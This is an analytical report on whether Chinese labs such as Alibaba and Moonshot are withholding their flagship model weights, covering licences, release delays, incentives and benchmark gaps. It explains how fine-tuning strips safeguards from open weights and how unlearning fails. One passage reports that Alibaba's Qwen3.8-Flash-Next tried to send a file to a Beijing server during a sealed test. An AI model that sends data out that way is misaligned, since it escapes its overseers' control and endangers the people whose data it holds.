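# Signs that Chinese AI labs may withhold their most capable models

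## What releasing model weights means, and how it became normal in China

Since early 2025, most of the leading Chinese developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have put their strongest models on the internet for anyone to download. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. In autumn 2026, the Chinese practice started to look less settled. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, did not offer its new Qwen4-Max for download; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, weakened a model's hacking skills before releasing it; and the Chinese government proposed export controls on the most capable models. Judging whether these are exceptions or the start of a change requires knowing what a developer gives away when it releases a model, and the ways it can give away less.

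### Weights, licences and size

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm runs text through the model and adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

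Without the weights file, a user must use the developer's app or its API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which other software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers. A model is closed if outsiders can reach it only in those ways, and open-weight if anyone can download its weights. A developer that releases a model's weights can still sell access to it. Moonshot, for example, can keep selling subscriptions and API access to a model after other companies start hosting it themselves.

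"Open source" is the older and looser term, and Chinese officials and companies tend to prefer it. Strictly, an open-source model comes with enough of its training data and code for outsiders to study how the developer made it, and hardly any well-known models meet that standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer publishes and under what licence. A scientist needs the data and code to reproduce a model, while someone who only wants to use it, for good or ill, needs the weights.

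The licence sets out what a downloader may legally do. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly everything, including commercial use. Restrictive ones may forbid commercial use or require large companies to ask permission first. The file will run for anyone who has it, though, and a licence can be enforced only against people a court can reach.

Most large Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Describing their size therefore takes two numbers. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token takes. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists DeepSeek's R1 at 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters,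 about four times as many as R1. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to estimate it by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. A model with 37 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 37 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

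### Why a release cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later in 2025. That model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If OpenAI deleted its page there, every existing copy would still work.

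The developer also cannot see how people use a model on their own machines. With an API, it can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can publish a corrected version of released weights, but it cannot make anyone install it.

Releasing the weights also weakens safeguards. Many of the protections around a closed model are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the weights at home can leave them out. Refusals that the developer has trained into the model are slightly harder to remove, but fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of chosen examples, can remove them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. They also point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download.

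Cost limits these risks. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A release also adds little danger if the model only matches tools that are already cheap and available, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

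A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once others have downloaded them. A company or government that changes its mind can therefore restrict only future models. Even strict export controls would not remove the copies of Chinese models already stored around the world.

### How open release became the Chinese norm

The practice started outside China. Meta popularised it in 2023 with its Llama models, and the French company Mistral led the field for a time. Alibaba was gaining ground by late 2024 with Qwen, a family of models in many sizes that other developers use as a base for their own. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, changed what other Chinese companies thought they had to do by publishing R1, which came close to the best closed models at reasoning.

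The start-ups adjusted quickly. Within the year, Moonshot published Kimi K2, Z.ai (a spin-off from Tsinghua University, also known as Zhipu) published GLM-4.5, and MiniMax published M2. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the large internet companies moved at different speeds during the same months. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, first built DeepSeek's model into its own products and then, from May 2025, released more models under its Hunyuan brand. Baidu, the search company, had kept its models closed for years, and its chief executive had spoken against open source, but it published the Ernie 4.5 series. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released selected parts of its work and focused on its Doubao app, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. Even Xiaomi, known for its phones, began to train and publish models under the name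 MiMo.

In March 2026 *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reported that most Chinese labs published their code and weights. ByteDance never fully joined in. The high point came that summer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was good enough that a Los Angeles entrepreneur ran it on a local server for work he had previously given to Anthropic's Claude Code. On 17 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to release the full weights within ten days. On the company's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI and Google also offer open-weight models, but they reserve their most capable systems for their own services.

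Estimates of how widely people use these models depend on what is counted. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025 and led by 1.15 billion to 723 million in March 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because some automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and some companies download a model once and then serve it to millions of users. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026, a pace that would give less than a billion in half a year. Either the rate more than tripled or, more likely, Alibaba includes more kinds of models and downloads from more websites.

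Usage data come mainly from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine busiest models were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These figures cover only one platform and leave out the developers' own apps and APIs. Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter is also more in volume than in spending. They took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task, according to OpenRouter figures in The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

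Dependence abroad may be the better measure of what would be at stake if the releases stopped. People who inspected the configuration files of Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, found that it was derived from DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists it with two models built on Qwen: another government-funded Japanese model, from the lab Abeja, and Singapore's Sea-Lion. If the releases stopped, these countries would keep the weights they have but would not get the next generation.

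### The public bodies involved

The companies decide what to publish, within limits that several Chinese institutions can change. The Commerce Ministry and the Science Ministry maintain the export catalogue, which lists technologies that need a licence to leave China or may not leave at all. As of the summer of 2026, companies had released their open-weight models abroad without export licences. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning commission, sets industrial policy, including on open-source AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services and reviews chatbots before they open to the public.

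TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has recommended that developers and open-source communities write clearer rules on disclosing risks and on prohibited uses. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings companies together, collected their voluntary safety commitments in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI that defines "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits a model must not cross.

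### Five forms of withholding

A developer's flagship is the most capable general model it offers at a given time. Withholding means deciding not to publish the flagship's weights, or publishing them late, in part, or in weakened form. In the clearest case, the developer never publishes the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or API.

For months, a delayed release can look the same as a refusal to publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks, meaning skills that help attackers as well as defenders. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access and opened the API, and it published the full weights only once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Until then, outsiders had only the company's word that the weights would come out. If a delay lasts until the developer has launched a stronger model, the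 published weights are no longer those of its flagship.

A developer can also release the smaller models in a family and withhold the largest. Download statistics would barely show this, because about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A company could therefore withhold its flagship model and still rank near the top by downloads.

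A restrictive licence can prevent a cloud company from selling the model in competition with the developer's own API, but once the weights are released, anyone willing to ignore the terms has the model's full abilities. A shift towards tighter licences would therefore be better evidence of commercial worries than of safety ones.

The last form is the capability-reduced release, in which the developer deliberately weakens a dangerous skill before publishing the flagship. How much this withholds depends on the method. When developers filter hazardous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, and Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences. Removing knowledge after training is much less reliable. They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading "unlearning" methods. Hacking is hard to filter out because attack and defence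 draw on much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it among the unsolved cases. A developer that trains a model with strong hacking skills and suppresses them just before release may have withheld less than it intended.

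## Which Chinese models have been released and which kept closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing its weights. It had kept its top Qwen models closed for most of the previous two years, and the one exception, Qwen3.8-Max, was only three months old. Some of the coverage still treated the closed release as a break with the past. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the model with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if those had all been open. Moonshot published the weights of its own new flagship less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max came out.

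The table lists the main Alibaba and Moonshot releases, with one each from DeepSeek and Z.ai for comparison. The delay is the time between a model's public launch and the release of its weights. A dash means that an entry is missing or does not apply.

| Model | Launch | Weights published | Delay | Licence | Form of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | At launch | None | MIT | None |
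| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | No | – | Proprietary | App and API only |
| Qwen3 family | April 2025 | At launch | None | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | At launch | None | Modified MIT | None |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | – | Proprietary | App and API only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | At launch | None | Modified MIT | None |
| Qwen3.5 family (eight models) | By March 2026 | At launch | None | Apache 2.0 | None |
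| Qwen3.6-Plus | April 2026 | No | – | Proprietary | API only |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | No | – | Proprietary | App and API only |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Moonshot's own | Short delay, limits on hosting companies |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 9 days | Alibaba's own | Short delay, text only, limits on hosting companies |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | After safety evaluations | – | – | Release in stages |
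| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | At most 12 days | – | Short delay, weakened hacking skills |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No | – | Proprietary | App and API only |

### Alibaba's open families and closed Max models

Alibaba has given the name Max to its most capable Qwen models since it released Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. It offered every Max model up to and including Qwen3.7-Max only through its API and chat app, while publishing the weights of smaller models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch. The Qwen team wrote on the download page for Qwen3.8-Max that it was opening a Max-class model for the first time.

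For part of 2025, though, it was roughly true that Alibaba's flagships were open. In April the company released the whole Qwen3 family for free download, which it announced in *Alibaba Introduces Qwen3, Setting New Benchmark in Open-Source AI with Hybrid Reasoning* on its corporate news site, Alizila. There was no Qwen3-Max yet, so every model in the newest generation was open, and the largest had probably overtaken the closed Qwen2.5-Max. That changed in September, when Alibaba scaled the same design up to more than a trillion parameters to make Qwen3-Max. Developers could use the new model through Qwen Chat and Alibaba's cloud but could not download it, as The Decoder reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*.

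In early 2026 Alibaba released both open and closed models. By the start of March it had published eight open Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 800 million parameters, small enough for a phone, to 397 billion. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's open-source lightweight Qwen models draw Musk's attention* (2026) describes the warm reception of the smallest ones. A month later Alibaba released three closed models within three days: an image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni, and Qwen3.6-Plus, built for agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

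In *The open-source runway*, Jordamøn (2026) interprets the April releases as a change of strategy and finds the same change in Alibaba's video models. Alibaba had published the Wan 2.1 and 2.2 video generators under Apache 2.0, and people had downloaded them more than 30 million times. It then offered Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only as paid services. More than 100 developers backed a request on the coding site GitHub asking whether Alibaba would release the Wan 2.5 weights, but it had not done so by April. Jordamøn calls Qwen3-Max the first major model that Alibaba launched without weights, which overlooks Qwen2.5-Max eight months earlier, but the shift toward closed releases in spring 2026 was still clear enough.

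Alibaba said little about its reasons. It said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes", which left the largest ones for paying customers. In May, Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud summit as a model for coding and long tasks. It kept that model's weights closed too, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another article in The Batch, treated this as normal practice for top-tier Qwen models since late 2025.

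Then Alibaba changed course. In July Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with a promise of open weights, and within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The state-run Global Times reported that Alibaba launched the model on Monday 3 August and said the weights would follow the next week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the weights arrived within a week of the launch. ApX ML's catalogue entry, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, dates their release to 12 August, which fits Alibaba's promise better.

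For those few months, outside developers could download the best model Alibaba had announced, Qwen3.8-Max. In August, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 58 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. That was 11 more than Qwen3.7-Max and one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but two fewer than Kimi K3. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Alibaba itself measured the new model at 56.6 and Qwen3.7-Max at 21.6.

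The published weights lack some features of the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, however. They handle only text and always produce reasoning before the answer. The hosted version also accepts images and video, can answer without the reasoning, and comes with Alibaba's own tools. The lack of vision matters more than it might in another model, because Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max to look at its own output, such as a rendered web page, and correct it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* also lists the million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as missing, but the download page gives a standard window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million.

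Few people could use even the reduced version. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 4.6 terabytes, and ApX ML lists a cluster of several machines as the minimum hardware. The Hugging Face page has shown 978 downloads in a month, while the model family as a whole has been downloaded hundreds of millions of times. Most developers got more from Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the family that can run on one good consumer machine. Alibaba released it complete, including its image capabilities, under Apache 2.0.

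On 26 August Alibaba was due to release another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, built on the design of the coming Qwen4 generation. According to TechNode, the release was meant to give outside developers time to prepare for the full Qwen4 family. It was reasonable that month to expect an open Qwen4-Max, although Alibaba had not promised one.

### The launch of Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made it generally available five days later. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion, so it costs less to run. Alibaba cut the overseas price from $2 to $1.50 per million input tokens and from $6 to $4.50 per million output tokens. The model also needs fewer tokens for the same work. On Alibaba's internal Work360 test, the average cost of a task fell by 58 per cent in yuan, according to TechNode's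 *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

In a press release quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba promised that "open-weight, smaller-scale models from the Qwen4 series" would come soon, but it gave no names, sizes, licence or date. If it does release them, it will return to its practice of September 2025 to July 2026, when its smaller models were open and the Max model was closed.

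It is less clear why Alibaba went back to closed weights. Bloomberg's report on the launch, published in The Straits Times as *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, doesn't give the company's reason. It mentions stronger security measures after a series of incidents that had raised worries about open-weight models. In one of those incidents, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that Alibaba's open model from August, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed-off environment. Stan links the safety work on Qwen4-Max to that scrutiny and reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills.

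There is little evidence that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max for safety. Like Alibaba, Moonshot removed cyber data from its newest flagship, but it did so in order to publish the weights. Alibaba has not said publicly that it considered this step insufficient. A commercial motive fits the facts at least as well, since keeping the model closed prevents other companies from hosting it in competition with Alibaba, which had just cut its price.

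Qwen3.8-Max's open weights print their reasoning in plain text before every answer. In longer conversations, the Qwen4-Max API returns reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software has to send back unchanged. Encryption makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on a stronger model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. Alibaba may have made the change to protect its work or for other reasons.

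Outsiders have perhaps not lost much so far by being unable to download Qwen4-Max, because they could already download a Chinese coding model of about the same strength, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the current version of DeepSWE and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2. Nobody had independently checked these figures at the launch, but Alibaba had little reason to inflate a competitor's scores.

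### Moonshot's short delays

Moonshot has been more consistent about releasing weights. It published Kimi K2's weights at launch in July 2025, as The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reported, and did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking that November. With K3, it began releasing the weights after the launch. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) dates the launch to 16 July, a day earlier than some press reports. For the next eleven days, customers could use the model only through Moonshot.

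In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI explained the gap by saying it was working out technical details with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software for running models. This is believable, since few existing systems could have run a model as large as K3 on the first day. The eleven-day gap also made Moonshot the only seller of its new flagship while interest was highest, but it was too short to matter much for access.

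K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern in the autumn. Moonshot announced it on 24 October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This time Moonshot also cited safety, saying it had filtered hacking material out of the training data because it did not want its open weights to push the limits of cyber capability further, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

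Between July and November 2026, Alibaba and Moonshot launched three flagships and said when they would release the weights: 27 July for K3, the following week for Qwen3.8-Max, and 4 November for K3.1 Pro. The first two sets of weights arrived on schedule and the third at most a day late. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a lab that gives a date is only delaying the release, and that a launch with no date for the flagship's weights, like Qwen4-Max's, is a stronger sign of withholding.

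### Licences that bind other hosting companies

While the delays stayed short, the licences became stricter. Willison's blog note *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) traces the change at Moonshot. Kimi K2 had the permissive MIT licence with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2". K2 Thinking carried the same condition. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggested that Moonshot may have worried about American companies building on Chinese models without admitting it. Kimi K2.6 still had a modified MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* catalogue page.

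Moonshot AI released K3 under a new licence, posted on the *Kimi-K3* download page. The licence keeps the display rule and adds a rule for companies that sell access to models, which it calls "Model as a Service". If such a company and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue from all sources in any twelve months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

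K3's licence exempts internal use, so a bank of any size can run the model for its own staff without asking Moonshot. A start-up that rents out K3 and earns $5 million a year doesn't need permission either. A large cloud company that sells access to the model has to negotiate first, even if it earns almost nothing from those sales. Companies that use K3 through Moonshot's official products or its certified partners are exempt from both rules.

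Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max, published two weeks later, has nearly the same structure. It requires attribution at the same thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Anyone whose model-hosting service or coding assistant, built on the model, brings in more than $50 million a year also needs a separate licence. Alibaba sells its own coding assistant, Qoder. ApX ML's catalogue lists the model under Apache 2.0, which would allow these uses without a separate licence, but that looks like a mistake. Vercel, which offers the model, also tells its customers that the licence restricts large model providers.

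Neither licence mentions hacking or weapons. Both impose their strictest terms on the companies best placed to undercut the developer's own API, and barely restrict researchers, small firms and internal users.

It is not clear whether the terms protected anyone's sales. On the day the K3 weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts usually undercut each other when a model's weights are open. Moonshot's agreements could have kept prices up, or a model this large may simply be expensive for everyone to run. One day of prices is not enough to tell which.

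### The other developers

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, making the release of the weights conditional on safety evaluations without setting a date. It could therefore have withheld the weights without breaking a promise, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba would have visibly broken their word by withholding theirs. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Kimi K3.

DeepSeek launched V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters, in late April 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). In August, Global Times still counted DeepSeek's models among China's open-source models, along with Qwen and GLM. V4 Flash, a smaller version of V4, was then the most used model on OpenRouter, at 7.22 trillion tokens in a week.

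MiniMax launched its H3 model on the same day as Qwen3.8-Max and published it immediately, with support from sixteen chipmakers and developer groups. H3 generates video clips of up to 15 seconds, so its release is weak evidence of what MiniMax would do with a language model strong enough to raise the same worries as K3. Tencent released Hy4 (also called Hunyuan 4) in early November. The Straits Times lists Tencent with Moonshot and Alibaba among companies that had recently tightened security. Tighter security alone does not show how open a company's model is, because Moonshot and Alibaba both tightened security but only Moonshot published its model.

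### Counting open flagships

Alibaba and Moonshot are the most useful labs to compare over time, because each launched a new flagship in the months before December 2025, the end of August 2026 and late November 2026. At the end of 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was open and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was closed. At the end of August 2026, both labs' flagships were open, if the text-only Qwen3.8-Max counts. After Qwen4-Max launched, only one was open. On this measure, November 2026 looks like a return to the position of a year earlier, with August as the exception.

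The exception was also brief, lasting about twelve weeks in total. In 2026 both companies' flagships were available for download from 12 August until Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and again from about 5 November until Qwen4-Max launched on 16 November. The total would be fifteen weeks if a model counted as open from its launch whenever the developer had given a date for releasing the weights.

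Whether Alibaba openly releases its flagship models depends on which models count as flagships. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, a third article in The Batch, described the eight open Qwen3.5 models as Alibaba's "latest flagship models". Alibaba was publishing its flagships in early 2026 if the term covers those models, but not if it refers to the Max line. This difference in usage probably explains much of the confusion in the press. The Max line is the better guide to what Alibaba withholds.

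Two companies also don't represent the whole industry well. Including ByteDance, which never fully adopted open release, would lower the share of open flagships at all three dates without showing any change. A decision by DeepSeek or Z.ai to close its next flagship would be more significant than Alibaba's, because either company would be giving up an established practice, while Alibaba had published only one Max model before it stopped.

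A count like this also includes only announced models. Moonshot measured the effect of its filtering by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without it. The unfiltered version was better at hacking, and Moonshot appears not to have released it, but K3.1 Pro still counts as an open flagship.

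## Whether open release is a catch-up strategy that ends at the frontier

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model, Moonshot's higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been free to download for eleven days. This fits poorly with one explanation of Chinese openness, that labs release their weights while they are behind and stop once they have a model worth protecting. If that explanation is right, the open releases of 2025 and 2026 were temporary, and we should see more labs close their flagships as Chinese models approach the frontier, the level of the best model anywhere.

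### What a lab gains and loses by opening a model

A lab that trails has trouble getting anyone to try its models. Foreign customers in particular may not want to send their data to a Chinese start-up they have never heard of, but open weights let them run the model on their own machines. This earns only some trust, and James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist whom Krywko interviewed, warns that outsiders still can't see what went into such a model and should be cautious about adopting it.

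Some people who start with free weights later pay for the developer's API or apps. Researchers may prefer an employer whose work the whole field can use. Other companies run the model on hardware the developer could not have bought.

Cheap open models can also hurt the leaders' margins. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI said it would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent. Anthropic then dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. The Business Times attributes both decisions to Chinese competition. A lab with little revenue loses less from such a price war than the companies it is chasing.

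But the lab also loses customers to other companies that host the same model, and it lets rivals study how the model works. A trailing lab loses little in either way, because few customers would have paid a high price for its model and stronger rivals have little to learn from it. A lab near the lead could charge more, so it has more revenue to lose, and every lab behind it would want to study its weights. It also needs publicity less. At some point these losses exceed the gains from open release, and the lab should keep the weights of its next flagship model private.

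A lab should open a model if A > h × R + M, where A is the yearly value of the extra users, recruits and outside hardware. R is the revenue the model would earn if it stayed closed, h is the share of that revenue other hosts would take if it were open, and M is the cost of what rivals copy. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's accounts.

| Illustrative example, $ million a year | Trailing lab | Leading lab |
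|---|---|---|
| Revenue if the model stays closed (R) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Gain from new users, reputation and recruits | 50 | 100 |
| Gain from other companies' hardware | 20 | 50 |
| Loss to other hosts, at 30% of revenue (h × R) | 30 | 600 |
| Loss from copied methods (M) | 10 | 300 |
| Net result of opening | +30 | −750 |

The trailing lab opens its model and the leading lab doesn't, mostly because of the difference in their revenue. The leading lab gains about twice as much from openness as the trailing lab, but it has twenty times as much income at risk.

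For a lab between the two, the licence can determine whether opening a model is worthwhile. Suppose a lab would earn $500 million from a closed model, gain $120 million by opening it and lose $50 million to copying. If other hosts take 30 per cent of the revenue, its losses total $200 million and it should stay closed. If the licence makes large hosts pay, and this cuts the lost share to 10 per cent, the losses fall to $100 million and the lab should open the model. Moonshot's licence for K3 works this way, and K3.1 Pro has the same conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

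The loss from copying is harder to estimate, because rivals can also learn a lot from a closed model. Lin William Cong, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told The Business Times that language models continually "teach" their competitors, who can train on the answers even if the weights stay secret. M should therefore include only what rivals learn from the weights beyond what they could learn from the API. If a lab hides its model's reasoning, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max in longer conversations, rivals learn less from the API and would gain more from open weights.

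### Other reasons to publish weights

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, puts more emphasis on hardware. Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked enough computing capacity. Chan told Krywko that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer the model.

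A lab loses no revenue when customers it lacks the hardware to serve go to other hosts. If the leading lab in the example above could serve only $1.4 billion of its $2 billion in demand, the $600 million that went to other hosts would cost it nothing, and its net loss from opening would shrink from $750 million to $150 million. American chip controls make Chinese labs more likely to be short of hardware, although Chan does not think the controls fully explain the releases.

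A cloud company has a different reason to open its models, because some developers who build on them will rent its computers to run them. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, led its push into open models and also wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to The Straits Times. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* interprets the mix of a closed Max model and smaller open ones as a way to protect the flagship while maintaining the open platform.

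Competition may also push labs to keep releasing open models when they would rather stop. Developers build their products around the models they can get most easily, so the first lab to stop gives its rivals a chance to attract those developers. Chan makes this argument about American companies, which he thinks risk losing ground to Chinese models: "I think it's a mistake to give up on open weight." The same reasoning applies among Chinese labs, whose models are easier to substitute for one another.

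Some founders say they simply believe in openness. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that open source was more of a cultural choice than a commercial one, and that it helped a company earn respect. He also doubted that closing a model would protect it for long. Moonshot ended its announcement of the K3.1 Pro weights with a promise to keep advancing "open intelligence". Such statements are also good publicity, so they are weak evidence unless a lab sticks to them when openness hurts its business.

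### How far Chinese models are from the frontier

Testing the catch-up argument requires knowing how far each model was from the lead when its developer decided whether to publish it. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index covers most of the models, but the firm keeps revising it. Version 4.1, introduced in June, gave its largest weight, 20 per cent, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, from late October, drops that test and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Scores from different versions are not comparable, so each row of the table uses only one version.

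| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading model | Chinese model | Points behind | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 | Open |
| July | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 57 | 4 | Open |
| August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Qwen3.8-Max, 58 | 5 | Open |
| Late October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 | Open |
| Late November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Qwen4-Max, at most 47 | At least 18 | Closed |

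The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the July scores come from its post three days before Moonshot published K3. The scoring version for the August row is inferred. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives no version number for Qwen3.8-Max's 58 points, but it puts Kimi K3 at 60, three points higher than in July. That fits version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis says raised scores slightly and put Opus 5 at 63.

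The evidence for the November row is also indirect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model, at 47 points, so Qwen4-Max cannot have scored higher.

The gap appeared to grow from 5 points in August to 12 in October, mostly because the tests changed. Under version 4.3, the strongest open model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new version bases 60 per cent of the score on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train on. Either the Chinese models had benefited from the old version's larger share of public questions, or the new version gives more weight to skills they lack. Both would mean that Chinese labs were further behind in the summer than the scores suggested.

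The gap then also grew because the top American score rose faster than the best Chinese model's. Between late October and late November, the American score on version 5 rose from 58 to 65, while K3.1 Pro's rose from 46 to 47, which widened the gap by about six points.

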